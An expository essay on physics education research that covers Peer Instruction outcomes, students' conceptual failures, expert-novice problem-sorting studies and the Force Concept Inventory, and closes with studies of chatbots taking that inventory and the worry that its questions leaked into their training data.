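Students might change their answers only because a neighbour sounds confident. In *Peer Instruction*, Crouch and Mazur (2001) describe a test of this in a second Harvard course that used less mathematics. At the end of the semester, students had to explain their answers to questions about the same ideas in new physical situations. About as many succeeded as had answered correctly in class after discussion, and significantly more than had answered correctly before it.

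Peer Instruction left less class time for worked problems, so Mazur wanted to know whether problem-solving had suffered. In 1991 he gave the class his 1985 final exam, which contained only quantitative problems. The average rose from 62.7 to 69.4 out of 100, and fewer students got very low scores. Crouch and Mazur put the effect size at 0.34, meaning the average rose by about a third of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student in 1991 would have beaten about 63% of the 1985 class.

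In the spring of 2000, 155 students taught with Peer Instruction averaged 7.4 out of 10 on a quantitative problem about electricity and magnetism. A year earlier, 178 students in a conventional version of the same course had averaged 5.5 on that problem. Scores on the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of ideas about force, also improved.

Mazur took these results as convincing evidence that understanding concepts improves performance on conventional problems. The results show fairly well that the new teaching did no harm, but the cause of the improvement is less certain. The 1985 and 1991 classes had different students, and Mazur did not use his standard tests of physics knowledge until 1990, so the later class may have started out stronger. The exam was six years old and may have circulated among students. In 2000 the two classes had different instructors, and the Peer Instruction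 class also solved problems in groups in weekly workshops. Students taught with Peer Instruction still did about ten homework problems a week, most of them quantitative.

Neither paper reports another exam with both the bulb question and the resistor problem after the change, so the results don't directly show how far Peer Instruction closed the gap between them.

### Failures that a course grade does not reveal

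In *How Deeply Are Our Students Learning?*, the article that contained the marble problem, Freeman, Mahajan and colleagues (2017) collected similar failures from their own classes and from earlier research. Most of these failures are compared with a course the students had passed or were taking, not with a second question on the same exam, so the comparison is looser than Mazur's. Some of the groups were also small.

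J. W. Warren, who taught physics at Brunel University in London, asked students to calculate the average velocity and average acceleration of a particle that goes round a semicircle while its speed rises steadily from 10 to 12 metres per second.

Velocity has a direction, so the average velocity is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the time. For a semicircle of radius r, that distance is 2r. The path is πr long and the average speed is 11 metres per second, so the trip takes πr/11 seconds. The average velocity is therefore 22/π, or about 7 metres per second, whatever the radius. The particle leaves in the opposite direction to the one it entered in, so its velocity changes by 10 + 12 = 22 metres per second. Dividing by the time gives an average acceleration of about 77/r. A student who treats velocity as speed would get an average velocity of 11 metres per second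 and an average acceleration of about 7/r, which is eleven times too small.

Warren wrote that students practically never got these answers. Freeman and colleagues put the question to 24 students at Olin College and 35 at MIT, all taking dynamics courses. One of the 59 found the average velocity and two found the average acceleration. Kausel criticised the question's wording because a driver going round a bend at a steady 55 miles per hour would call the velocity constant. That may account for some of the wrong answers, but Warren had first asked his students which of speed, velocity and acceleration are vectors (quantities with a direction), which should have warned them.

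Warren also asked science and engineering students to draw the horizontal forces on a car moving round a circle at constant speed on a windless day. Air resistance pushes the car backwards, so the friction from the road has to point inwards and slightly forwards for the total force to point to the centre. Only 3 of 148 diagrams showed the friction in the right direction, while 51 included a centrifugal force.

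Frederick Reif and Sue Allen at Berkeley, with colleagues at the University of Washington, asked for the direction of a pendulum bob's acceleration at five points of its swing, including both ends and the bottom. The acceleration is not zero at any point. At the ends the bob is about to move, so it accelerates along its path, and at the bottom its direction is changing, so it accelerates straight up. If the pendulum swings out to 60 degrees from the vertical, its acceleration is about 8.5 metres per second squared at the ends and 9.8 at the bottom. According to Physics Today (1986), many students say that the acceleration is zero at the ends, where the bob stops for an instant, or at the bottom, where its speed is greatest. The mistake at the ends is the same one that leads to mg in the marble problem.

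None of the 124 students who had studied acceleration in an introductory course answered the pendulum question correctly. Three of 22 graduate teaching assistants and two of 11 students taking their PhD qualifying exam did. Reif and Allen (1992), in *Cognition for interpreting scientific concepts*, found marked deficiencies even in some experienced scientists.

Some of the MIT article's examples come closer to a true pair, because students could evaluate an integral but could not set it up. One exam question asked them to set up the integral for the moment of inertia of a uniform rectangular block spinning about a vertical axis through its centre. Moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make an object spin faster, and each piece of the object contributes its mass times the square of its distance from the axis. With z vertical, that squared distance is x² + y². Almost no student wrote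 this, and some wrote x² + y² + z², the squared distance from the centre of the block. That formula would make a thin pencil as hard to spin about its length as end over end.

Freeman and colleagues saw the same problem in statistics. To find the probability that one medical treatment works better than another, students had to integrate over the region where the first treatment's success rate exceeds the second's. Few could work out the limits of the integral, but students readily evaluated it when given the limits. Both tasks concern the same integral, which makes the comparison cleaner than Mazur's in that respect, but the article doesn't give how many students succeeded at each.

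Students in a circuits course at MIT built a supply that they could set anywhere from 0 to 10 volts by turning a dial on a 5,000-ohm variable resistor. A LEGO motor that turned on at only 0.3 volts with a laboratory supply would not start with theirs. The students could write the model but could not use it to explain why.

The motor's resistance was 5 ohms. With the dial halfway, the current passes through 2,500 ohms before it reaches the motor, so nearly all of the 10 volts drops across the resistor and the motor gets about 0.02 volts. By the same arithmetic, the motor should start in the last 3% or so of the dial's range, which would be easy to miss. Instead of reasoning this way, almost all the students applied the formulas for parallel resistors and voltage dividers several times, got an expression too complicated to interpret, and plotted it by computer. Their algebra may have been correct,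 so a grader who checked only the formula could have given them full marks.

The programming example is Elliot Soloway's "rainfall problem" from the 1980s. Students at the end of a one-semester computer science course had to write a program that averages the non-negative numbers in a list, stopping at the end of the list or at the first −999. For the list 3, −2, 5, −999, 10, the answer is 4. A program that ignores the stop marker gives 6, and one that leaves −2 out of the sum but still counts it gives about 2.7. Across the United States, only about 30% of students wrote a correct algorithm, even when graders ignored syntax errors. Freeman and colleagues found similar percentages at MIT before and after their own course. But the rainfall problem may instead measure the ability to combine steps, since a student could understand each step and still fail to put them together.

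Written questions can also miss what students know. To teach the marble problem, Freeman and colleagues ask a student to lay a hand on a table. They rest a small rock on the hand, and the student agrees that it doesn't hurt. Then they lift the rock about a metre and count down to dropping it, and the student pulls the hand away. The student evidently expects a force much greater than the rock's weight, although most students chose a smaller force on paper.

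### A worked solution followed by two questions

In Mazur's exam, the conventional and conceptual questions concerned different circuits. Morphew and Mestre (2018) asked both kinds of question about one situation in *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics*. They recruited 68 students at the University of Illinois who had scored in the bottom third on the first two midterms of a mechanics course. A few days before the third midterm, the students watched a roughly five-minute video in which an expert solved a difficult problem about a disk and two strings. Each principle appeared in the video beside the equation that expressed it.

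The students then tried an isomorphic problem, which uses the same principles but different objects. A weight of mass m hangs from a string wound round a disk, and the disk turns as the weight falls. Newton's second law for the weight gives mg − T = ma, where T is the tension in the string and a is the weight's acceleration. Two more equations describe the disk's rotation and link it to the weight's fall. Solving all three gives an acceleration of 5.5 metres per second squared, which means the tension is only about 44% of mg.

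In the conceptual question, someone pulled the string with a tension of exactly mg in place of the weight. Students had to say whether the disk's angular acceleration (how quickly its rotation speeds up) would be larger, smaller or the same, and explain why. It would be about 2.3 times as large, because the tension is now the full mg.

Morphew and Mestre counted the calculation as correct if a student set up all three equations, even if they made an arithmetic mistake. Sixteen of the 68 students did this. Ten of the 68 chose the right answer to the conceptual question, but only three of them explained it correctly. Two of the other seven wrote that the force was the same in both cases, which contradicts the answer they chose. Guessing among three options would have produced about 23 right answers, so most students were not guessing. Of those who chose a wrong option, 93% explained that the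 force or tension was the same in both cases.

Twelve of the sixteen students who solved the calculation did not choose the right answer to the conceptual question a few minutes later. This is more striking than a low score on an unrelated question, because the equation they had used correctly, mg − T = ma, implies that the tension T is less than mg whenever the weight is accelerating downwards.

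Morphew and Mestre's sample is too small to support their conclusion that the two abilities are unrelated in struggling students. Four of the 16 solvers (25%) chose the right answer, against 6 of the 52 others (12%). If there were no link, a difference at least that large in the solvers' favour would still appear by chance about one time in six, so the data are compatible with no link or a moderate one. The study also covers only weak students who had probably not yet begun to revise, and Morphew and Mestre suspect that the link is stronger among high performers.

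The students' written work gives more direct evidence of template matching than their scores do. In the video, a string tied to a wall pulls on the disk and affects the answer, while in the new problem, the strings hold the disk to the ceiling and don't affect its rotation. Thirteen of the 68 students still tried to include the tension in the ceiling strings, apparently carrying over part of the video's solution because the new diagram also had a string fixed to something.

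Morphew and Mestre also describe a pair of questions by Kryjevskaia, Stetzer and Le that need no calculation. A horizontal force of 30 newtons pulls on a 10-kilogram block, which stays at rest. The coefficient of static friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip, is 0.4. Over 80% of students correctly said that the friction equals the pull. When only the coefficient changed, to 0.6, about a fifth of the students abandoned this reasoning and said that the friction would be larger. They probably used the formula that multiplies the coefficient by the block's weight. That formula gives the most friction the surface can supply, about 39 newtons in the first case and 59 in the second, but 30 newtons is enough to keep the block at rest in both.

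## How novices and experts read a problem

Exam scores show how many students get a question wrong, but not what they noticed when they read it. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh studied what people notice by asking them to group physics problems by how they would solve them, without solving any.

### The sorting experiment

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave the same 24 problems to eight novices and eight experts. The novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, and the experts were advanced PhD students in physics. The problems, each typed on a card, came from eight chapters of a standard textbook, Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*. Without pencil or paper, the participants grouped the problems they would solve in similar ways.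 They then sorted the cards a second time and explained their groups.

Experts made 8.4 categories on average and novices made 8.6, and people in both groups sorted the cards almost the same way a second time. The groups differed in what the problems in a category had in common. Seven of the eight novices paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired one of those problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both.

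Half the novices had a category for inclined planes, and three had one for pulleys. Six of the eight experts had a category for Newton's second law, six had one for energy, and six had one for momentum. The novices grouped problems by object, or by a physics term in the text such as "friction". They did more than match words, since they recognised a merry-go-round and a rotating disk as the same kind of object.

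Experts took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices. Chi and colleagues suggest that the experts had to process each problem more deeply to find the principle behind it.

### Two problems that differ only in the question

The researchers put together twenty more problems in which the same objects appeared but different laws applied, because the textbook problems had not been chosen to separate surface features from deep structure. In two of the new problems, a man lowers himself to the ground from a height X by holding a rope that passes over a massless, frictionless pulley to a block lighter than he is. In one, the unknown is the tension in the rope, and in the other, it is the speed at which he hits the ground.

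Suppose the man has a mass of 80 kilograms, the block 60 kilograms, and the height is 5 metres. The tension problem requires applying Newton's second law to both the man and the block, which gives an acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared and a tension of 672 newtons. Conservation of energy gives the speed more quickly, without requiring the tension. The man falls 5 metres while the block rises 5 metres, so gravity supplies 20 × 9.8 × 5 = 980 joules. This becomes the kinetic energy of the man and block, which have a combined mass of 140 kilograms and move at the same speed, so that speed is 3.7 metres per second.

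Chi and colleagues published the sorts of four people.

| Sorter | Tension problem | Speed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with one mechanics course | "Always a block of some mass hanging down" | Same group |
| Fourth-year physics undergraduate | Force problems with a massless pulley | Same group |
| Physics PhD student | Statics, or balanced forces | Conservation of energy |
| Physics professor | Newton's second law | Conservation of energy |

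The sorts fit the pattern the researchers predicted, but four people is a very small sample, and the sorts are less clear-cut than they look. The PhD student separated the two problems but gave the tension problem an odd label, since the man speeds up as he falls and the forces on him therefore do not balance. The undergraduate's grouping is defensible because Newton's second law also gives the speed. A man who accelerates at 1.4 metres per second squared over 5 metres reaches 3.7 metres per second. Where two laws would work, Chi and colleagues assigned the problem to the law that their assistant, an engineering student, judged simpler or more elegant.

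Another of the novice's groups is stronger evidence. He put two problems under "Conservation of Energy", which sounds like an expert's category. The researchers had deliberately worded both in terms of energy, although the main principle in each is conservation of momentum. So a student can name a principle and still be responding to the problem's wording.

### Larger classes and other problem sets

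The experiment became the standard account of expertise in physics, and later researchers found the contrast much less sharp.

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked experts and novices to judge whether two mechanics problems would be solved similarly. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but they clearly judged less well when problems looked alike. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use deep structure under certain conditions. In a second experiment, among novices with the same amount of experience, those who made more use of principles sorted problems more like experts and scored higher in problem solving.

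That link could mean that thinking about principles helps, or that stronger students do both. An experiment by Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues somewhat supports the first reading. They had novices work through questions about principles, concepts and procedures while analysing problems, and the novices' judgements of similarity became more like experts'.

The eight novices in Pittsburgh may also have been atypical. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh (2011) gave 25 mechanics problems to 403 students in three introductory classes, 21 physics graduate students and seven professors. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh (2016) compared the students' categories with the original ones. The table shows the percentage of each group that used a category. The last column is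 a class of 180 students taking calculus-based physics.

| Category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | Calculus-based class (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | – | 18% |
| Pulleys | 38% | – | 2% |
| Kinetic energy | 50% | – | 6% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Newton's second law | – | 75% | 38% |
| Energy principles | – | 75% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 64% |

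Mason and Singh found it hard to explain why none of the original novices used Newton's second law or energy principles when so many of their own students did. Part of the answer may be that Chi and colleagues listed only categories that at least two people in a group had used, so a dash in the table means that no one or only one person used that category. The problems also differed. Only seven of the original 24 survive, and the calculus-based class did not sort them. A class of 109 students in an algebra-based course did, and 31% of them used energy principles as a category for the seven problems, while 19% used inclined planes.

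These figures count anyone who used a category, even for a single problem. Mason and Singh also judged whether each problem was in a "good" category, one based on the principles that solve it. On average, the calculus-based class placed 34% of the problems in good categories, and an algebra-based class that sorted the same set placed 19%. So introductory students knew the names of the principles but mostly did not sort by them.

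The experts also varied. Many of the graduate students did no better than students in the calculus-based class, and the graduate students as a group were closer to that class than to the professors. Chi and colleagues had used graduate students as their experts.

Sorting tasks sometimes understated what people knew. When Mason and Singh asked a student in an interview why he had filed a problem under "friction", he replied that "force" was too vague, because Newton's laws solve so many problems. Students sometimes chose such labels while knowing that Newton's second law would solve the problem. Professors were more confident that a broad category would not seem vague. Marking "friction" as a novice's answer may therefore measure confidence about what kind of answer is expected.

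Opinions also differ on what an expert's sort should look like. When Mason and Singh asked several professors whether elegance should decide the category, many answered that any category based on a correct method was expert-like.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, tried to avoid the problem by not scoring the sorts. Eighteen professors and 23 novices at Michigan State University sorted 50 problems. For every two people, the researchers counted the pairs of problems that one had put together and the other had not. They then looked for the main ways the 41 sorts differed.

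The largest difference was between "stackers," who made a few large piles and often put one problem in several of them, and "spreaders," who made many small piles. Both groups included professors and novices. Expertise was only the second-largest source of variation. The researchers suggest that card sorting may reveal more about how people organize things than about their physics.

Wolf and colleagues report that, according to an informal survey of researchers, most attempts to repeat the original experiment fail and the failures go unpublished. They describe an earlier attempt by G. Henry Veldhuis, who gave four sets of problems to students and professors. He could draw no conclusion from the two sets that resembled the original or used similar textbook problems. The contrast appeared, at least for the professors, in the two sets he had built so that each problem had exactly one principle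 and one surface feature.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, then asked which problems separate experts from novices, and found that surprisingly few were enough if chosen carefully. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, concludes that such a set, which he calls "rigged", has to cover a wide range of chapters, require different kinds of procedure and consist of easy problems.

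"Rigged" is harsher than necessary, since any test that separates two ways of thinking is rigged in this sense. But results from such a set show that novices can be drawn to surface features, not how often this happens with ordinary homework. Problems chosen because they separate one group of 41 people may also separate the next group less well.

The same caution applies when a machine does the sorting. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI language model, to sort 60 questions from two of his old final exams by how similar their solutions were. Its categories included forces and Newton's laws, energy and work, circuits, and optics. It had no category for ramps or pulleys, and Kortemeyer judged the result "not novice-like".

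But the categories read like chapter titles, which any model trained on physics textbooks has seen many times. The optics group contained problems on polarisation, lenses and image resolution, which need different laws. The exams were also not designed to make surface features and principles conflict, so the sort could not show which the model would follow if they did.

### Experts recognise types too

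Experts also match patterns, which is the larger objection to the simple contrast. A physicist who reads about a man on a rope and immediately thinks "energy" has recognised a type of problem and recalled the method that goes with it.

Chi and colleagues asked two physicists who taught introductory mechanics to think aloud while deciding on a basic approach to each of the twenty problems. One of them named a possible principle after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. Chi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which students, too, could sometimes identify the type of an algebra problem from its first phrase, such as "a river steamer", which suggests a question about travelling with and against a current.

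*Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) reviews chess experiments in which masters searched no further ahead than novices but remembered a position from a game far better after seeing it for five seconds. Masters recognised familiar clusters of three to six pieces where novices saw single pieces. They did not simply have better memories, because their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Jill Larkin and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the same argument about physics in *Science* in 1980. They described an expert's knowledge as indexed by a large number of patterns, which lead the expert to the relevant part in a fraction of a second.

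If both groups recognise problem types, the difference must be in which features they recognise and what they do next. In one of the twenty problems, a block is dropped from a height onto a spring, and the solver has to find the spring's maximum compression. The physicist thought of conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped. She then read on to check whether the principle applied. It did, because the problem had a clear beginning and end and nothing dissipated the energy.

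A novice who had earned an A in mechanics noticed gravity, which gave him F = Mg, and a spring, which gave him F = kx, where k is the spring's stiffness and x its compression. Both equations contained F, so he set them equal. As in the mistake that gives mg for the marble, he treated the forces as balanced, although the block is stationary only for an instant at maximum compression. If the spring shortens by one centimetre when the block rests on it, his equation gives one centimetre however far the block falls. Energy conservation gives about 15 centimetres if the block falls a metre before it touches the spring.

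The physicists and the novices picked out similar words in the problems but inferred different things from them. In a separate exercise, eight graduate students and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, and the graduate students' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. When they explained their choice of approach, novices mentioned friction, gravity, pulleys and springs, while the physicists mentioned things that no problem stated outright, such as "before and after situations" or the absence of an external force.

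Michelene Chi and Kurt VanLehn built on this in a 2012 paper on how people see deep structure. They proposed that experts start from the same surface features as everyone else, work out how those features interact, and then notice relationships between the interactions. In the marble problem, the surface features include a falling marble, a steel table and a bounce. The fall and the bounce together mean that the velocity reverses, and steel on steel means that contact is brief. An expert who relates these two facts sees a large change of momentum in a very short time, which requires a large force. Chi and VanLehn called the idea speculative, but it would explain why telling students to look for the deep structure may not help unless they also practice the steps that lead to it.

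Experts also remember the conditions under which a method works. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they could about a type of problem, such as one with an inclined plane. One expert said to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth, and the work done by friction if it is not. The novices described the objects just as fully, but mostly advised finding quantities such as the angle or the mass. One novice listed several conditions, such as the block being at rest, without saying what to do if they held.

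Template matching, as defined at the start, leaves out this check on whether a method fits. The experts used stored types but knew their limits, at least when someone gave them time to say so. They did not always apply that knowledge. Mason and Singh found that even professors put some problems under the wrong principle. They compared this with physicists who thought that a pendulum's acceleration is zero at the bottom of its swing, which is true of a block on a spring as it passes its midpoint. Mason and Singh suggest that experts retrieve such results ready-made instead of reasoning about the situation in front of them. When they asked some of the professors to reconsider or to outline a solution, those professors corrected their mistakes.

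### Listening to people solve problems

Sorting tasks show how people group problems before they start solving them. Researchers have also recorded people as they work, either thinking aloud alone or talking with a partner.

Larkin and her colleagues found that novices tended to work backwards from the quantity the problem asked for. They looked for an equation that contained it, then for equations to find any other unknowns. Experts tended to work forwards, using the given quantities to find new ones until they reached the answer. Some of the evidence came from very few people, and one study compared a single expert with a single novice.

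Working forwards on a routine problem may be a sign of a well-learned procedure rather than deeper thought, because people can work forwards with confidence only when they already know roughly where the solution leads. A novice who searches backwards from the unknown may be reasoning more, though less efficiently.

Kortemeyer's elevator problem shows that the backward method can reach a correct answer without much physics. A woman of 60 kilograms stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale have a combined mass of 815 kilograms, the cable pulls with 9,410 newtons, and the task is to find the scale reading. The reading is m(g + a), where m is the woman's mass and the acceleration a is unknown. The acceleration is the cable's pull divided by the total mass, minus g, or 0.95 metres per second squared. Putting that into the first formula gives 645 newtons.

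The next part of the problem is set on the Moon, with gravity taken as a fifth of Earth's and the same pull in the cable. A student can repeat the whole calculation and get 645 newtons again. A student who had worked in symbols would have seen that g cancels, so the reading is the cable's pull multiplied by the woman's share of the total mass. Finally, a toddler of 12 kilograms, a fifth of the woman's mass, takes her place on Earth. The reading is then 137 newtons, not the 129 a student might get by dividing by five, because the total mass has changed too.

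In 2007, Jonathan Tuminaro and Edward Redish at the University of Maryland described a way of solving problems that they called "recursive plug-and-chug". They had filmed students in an algebra-based physics course doing homework in groups. A student picks the quantity to find, looks for an equation that contains it, and checks whether everything else in the equation is known. If not, the student makes the missing quantity the new target and starts again. The student can do all of this without understanding what the equations describe.

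In another pattern, students found a worked example and replaced its quantities with those of their own problem, which is close to pure template matching. But Tuminaro and Redish also recorded students telling a causal story about what would happen. They treated all of these as activities that students can take up, rather than as types of student. A recording of one homework session may therefore understate what a student could do if asked for an explanation.

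David Hammer's interviews suggest why students might choose template matching over making sense of the physics. His 1989 paper follows two students, whom he called Liza and Ellen, through an introductory physics course at the University of California, Berkeley. Liza was content to accept formulas from the instructor and learn when to use them. Ellen tried to reconcile each formula with her own sense of how things move. Her approach worked for a while, but the course moved faster than she could make sense of it, and she gave it up. Two students can't show how common this is, but their cases do show that template matching can be a reasonable response to a fast course, and that a student who ends up doing it may have started out trying to understand the formulas.

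Bruce Sherin found evidence that students can see meaning even in formulas. In a study published in 2001, he filmed pairs of engineering students solving physics problems at a whiteboard. He argued that they had learned to associate simple patterns of symbols with ideas, and he called these pairings symbolic forms. For example, a sum can mean that a whole has several parts, and an equals sign between two forces can mean that they balance. A quantity in the denominator can mean that the result shrinks as that quantity grows.

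One pair of students believed that the coefficient of friction should be smaller for heavier objects. They wrote an equation for it with a constant term plus a second term that had the mass in the denominator. They were not recalling the equation, since no textbook contains it, and they could explain what each part was for. The equation expressed their idea accurately, but the idea was wrong, because in the standard account the coefficient does not depend on the object's weight.

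Reading an equation in this way could help with the marble. Newton's second law gives N = mg + ma. A student who reads the right-hand side as the marble's weight plus the force needed to accelerate it upwards will not answer mg.

Recordings like these show the order in which people do things and the reasons they give, which a score does not. They are weaker evidence about what people know. Chi, Glaser and Rees found it difficult to identify differences in knowledge from recordings of problem solving, which is partly why they used sorts and other tasks. When people recognize something in a fraction of a second, they may have nothing to report. The novice with the spring said nothing until he had read the whole problem, so Chi and colleagues had to infer which phrase had prompted which equation.

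A language model's written solution raises a similar difficulty. When Kortemeyer gave GPT-5 Thinking the elevator problem, it worked in symbols, pointed out that g cancels and got 137 newtons for the toddler. When told to act like an undergraduate, it wrote more casually but used much the same method. The solution reads like an expert's, but Kortemeyer had published a study built around the problem about a decade earlier, so the model may have seen it in training. Its written steps also need not match the computation that produced the answer.

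## Concept inventories, given to students and to chatbots

The wrong options on a concept inventory are common misconceptions, so a student's choice among them suggests what the student believes. The inventory can therefore give a teacher some of the information that interviews provide, even for a lecture class of 300, where interviewing every student would take too long.

The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. Its 30 questions about motion and force require no calculation. It grew out of the test by Halloun and Hestenes that had surprised Mazur at Harvard.

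### How an inventory is built

To build a concept inventory, researchers first interview students using open questions, then turn recurring wrong answers into multiple-choice options. According to *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), they also try to learn the different ways students interpret a question. Questions that students misread for reasons unrelated to physics must be reworded or removed.

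The next step is validation, in which physicists check that each question has one defensible answer, pilot classes take the test, and statistical checks show whether students who do well overall also tend to get each question right. Gerace and Beatty (2005) write in *Teaching vs. Learning* that the Force Concept Inventory followed extensive interview research and is meant to reveal whether students grasp ideas such as Newton's third law intuitively.

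In one of its questions, someone pushes a box across a horizontal floor at constant speed and then stops pushing. The box immediately starts slowing to a stop, because friction is now the only horizontal force on it. In one wrong option, the box keeps moving at constant speed for a while before slowing down. A student who chooses it probably believes that a push stays in a moving object until it runs out. In a teacher's own multiple-choice test, by contrast, the wrong options are often numbers produced by algebra mistakes.

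### Lectures and practice problems

Teachers usually give the inventory at the start and end of a course. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, collected such scores for 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. The classes started from very different levels, so he compared them by *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

g = (average score after − average score before) ÷ (100 − average score before)

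A class that rises from 40% to 54% has gained 14 of a possible 60 points, so g is 0.23. A class that rises from 70% to 84% has also gained 14 points, but out of a possible 30, so g is 0.47.

Fourteen of the courses, with 2,084 students, made little or no use of methods that get students to work on ideas in class and receive immediate feedback. Their average gain was 0.23. The other 48 courses used methods of this kind, such as Peer Instruction, and their average gain was 0.48. A class that started at 40% would finish at 54% with a gain of 0.23 and at 69% with a gain of 0.48.

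The University at Buffalo's *Evidence of Active Learning's Effectiveness* describes the difference as almost two standard deviations. That figure is based on the spread of course averages, which vary much less than individual students' scores, so it makes the effect look bigger than it would be for one student. Hake also relied on instructors to send him their data, and he acknowledged that those with high gains were more likely to do so. The survey is therefore better evidence that large gains are possible than of how often interactive teaching produces them.

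Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. These students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics, but still had many of the well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved was barely related to conceptual understanding.

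The students estimated how many problems they had solved, and errors in those estimates would weaken any correlation. Every student had solved at least 300 problems, so the study can't show whether the first 300 helped. It does show that a student can use the formulas fluently and still have the misconceptions.

In a 2014 follow-up, Taejin Byun and Gyoungho Lee studied 49 students at a Korean science high school who had solved about 2,200 problems on average. The number of problems solved had no significant correlation with scores on the Force Concept Inventory or with exam results. In a group of 49, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Byun and Lee looked closely at four of the students and judged that how they studied mattered more than how many problems they had done.

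Gerace and Beatty blame the problems, which mostly need one principle and resemble examples from the latest lecture. They compare two versions of a problem about a man on a ladder. The ladder leans against a frictionless wall, and friction with the floor keeps it from slipping. The conventional version gives the masses, lengths and angle and asks for the friction. The other version gives no numbers and asks whether the friction increases, decreases or stays the same as the man climbs.

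The friction increases as the man climbs. The higher he stands, the more his weight tends to turn the ladder about its foot, so the wall has to push back harder, and the friction has to balance the wall's push. For an 80-kilogram man on a very light ladder at 60 degrees to the floor, the friction is about 110 newtons when he is a quarter of the way up and about 450 newtons at the top. A student could correctly solve the conventional version, with the man on one rung, for a hundred ladders without noticing that the friction depends on where he stands.

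### What the score measures

Physics education researchers have argued since the 1990s about what a score on the Force Concept Inventory means. The test's creators had grouped its questions by six aspects of the concept of force. If students held a coherent concept, their answers to questions in the same group should have been correlated. In a 1995 paper in The Physics Teacher, Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller reported that the answers were only weakly correlated, and concluded that the test might measure scattered pieces of knowledge.

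Hestenes and Halloun replied that this is to be expected of students who don't yet have a coherent concept. They defended the total score as the meaningful result and treated about 60% as the point where a student begins to think in Newtonian terms. Both sides could be right, since a high score is hard to get with scattered knowledge, but it's hard to tell from a middling score which ideas a student has.

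A low score may also reflect what a course covered. *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory* (Caballero, Greco and colleagues, 2011) reports results for over 5,000 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology who took either a traditional mechanics course or a newer one called Matter & Interactions. Students in the traditional course did better on every concept in the test. But their course had also spent a larger share of its lectures and homework on those concepts, and this share tracked the differences in scores. Students in a course that spends its time on other physics will score lower on this test even if they understand that physics well.

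A question can also be harder for one group of students than for another with similar skills. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg, nearly all tested before taking the course. They used a statistical model to match students on skills such as handling vectors and reading graphs, then checked whether matched students were equally likely to answer each question correctly. The difference was large on 14 of the 30 questions. On one question, 63% of the American students and 8% of the South African students were right. On another, about an elevator, 56% of the South African students and 14% of the American students were right.

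Naylor and colleagues think these differences reflect how the two groups reason about physics. The matching supports the claim that the differences exist, but "large" refers to the groups' raw success rates, which also depend on schooling and perhaps on the language of the test. Either way, two students with the same total score may have quite different strengths.

This matters more when the test-taker is a machine. At best, an inventory is what Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, a set of questions that test-takers can answer correctly only if they understand the concept, and this holds only for test-takers who make the kinds of mistakes students make.

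### Chatbots on the Force Concept Inventory

Researchers gave ChatGPT the inventory within weeks of the chatbot's release in November 2022. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, reported a score of 18 out of 30, exactly the 60% threshold. ChatGPT made some of the same mistakes as students, such as the idea that an object that acts on another exerts the greater force.

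Chatbots' scores rose quickly. In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) found that, by some measures, the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5 matched or beat the median student after a semester of college physics, and the GPT-4 version was nearly indistinguishable from an expert on introductory mechanics. In *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with 121 first-semester engineering students in Germany. GPT-4 took only text at the time, so they described the test's pictures in words. It got over 80% right. By 2025 Kortemeyer and others had tested its successor, GPT-4o, on 54 physics inventories in 35 languages.

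These scores are hard to interpret because of contamination. PhysPort, the site that distributes the inventory, gives it only to physics instructors and researchers, but over three decades its questions and answer key have spread across the web. Kortemeyer suspected at once that ChatGPT had trained on them. A model that has memorised the answers to 24 of the 30 questions and can work out half of the other six would score 27, or 90%, the same as a model that has memorised nothing but can work out nine questions in ten.

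One experiment suggests that GPT-4o does not rely only on memorised answers. Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, had GPT-4o translate the test into 53 languages and back into English, and answer each version. Some translations accidentally changed the physics. In one question, "arithmetic sum" became "vector sum" in two of the options, which made a different option correct. GPT-4o chose the newly correct option, not the original one it would have chosen if it were repeating a memorised letter.

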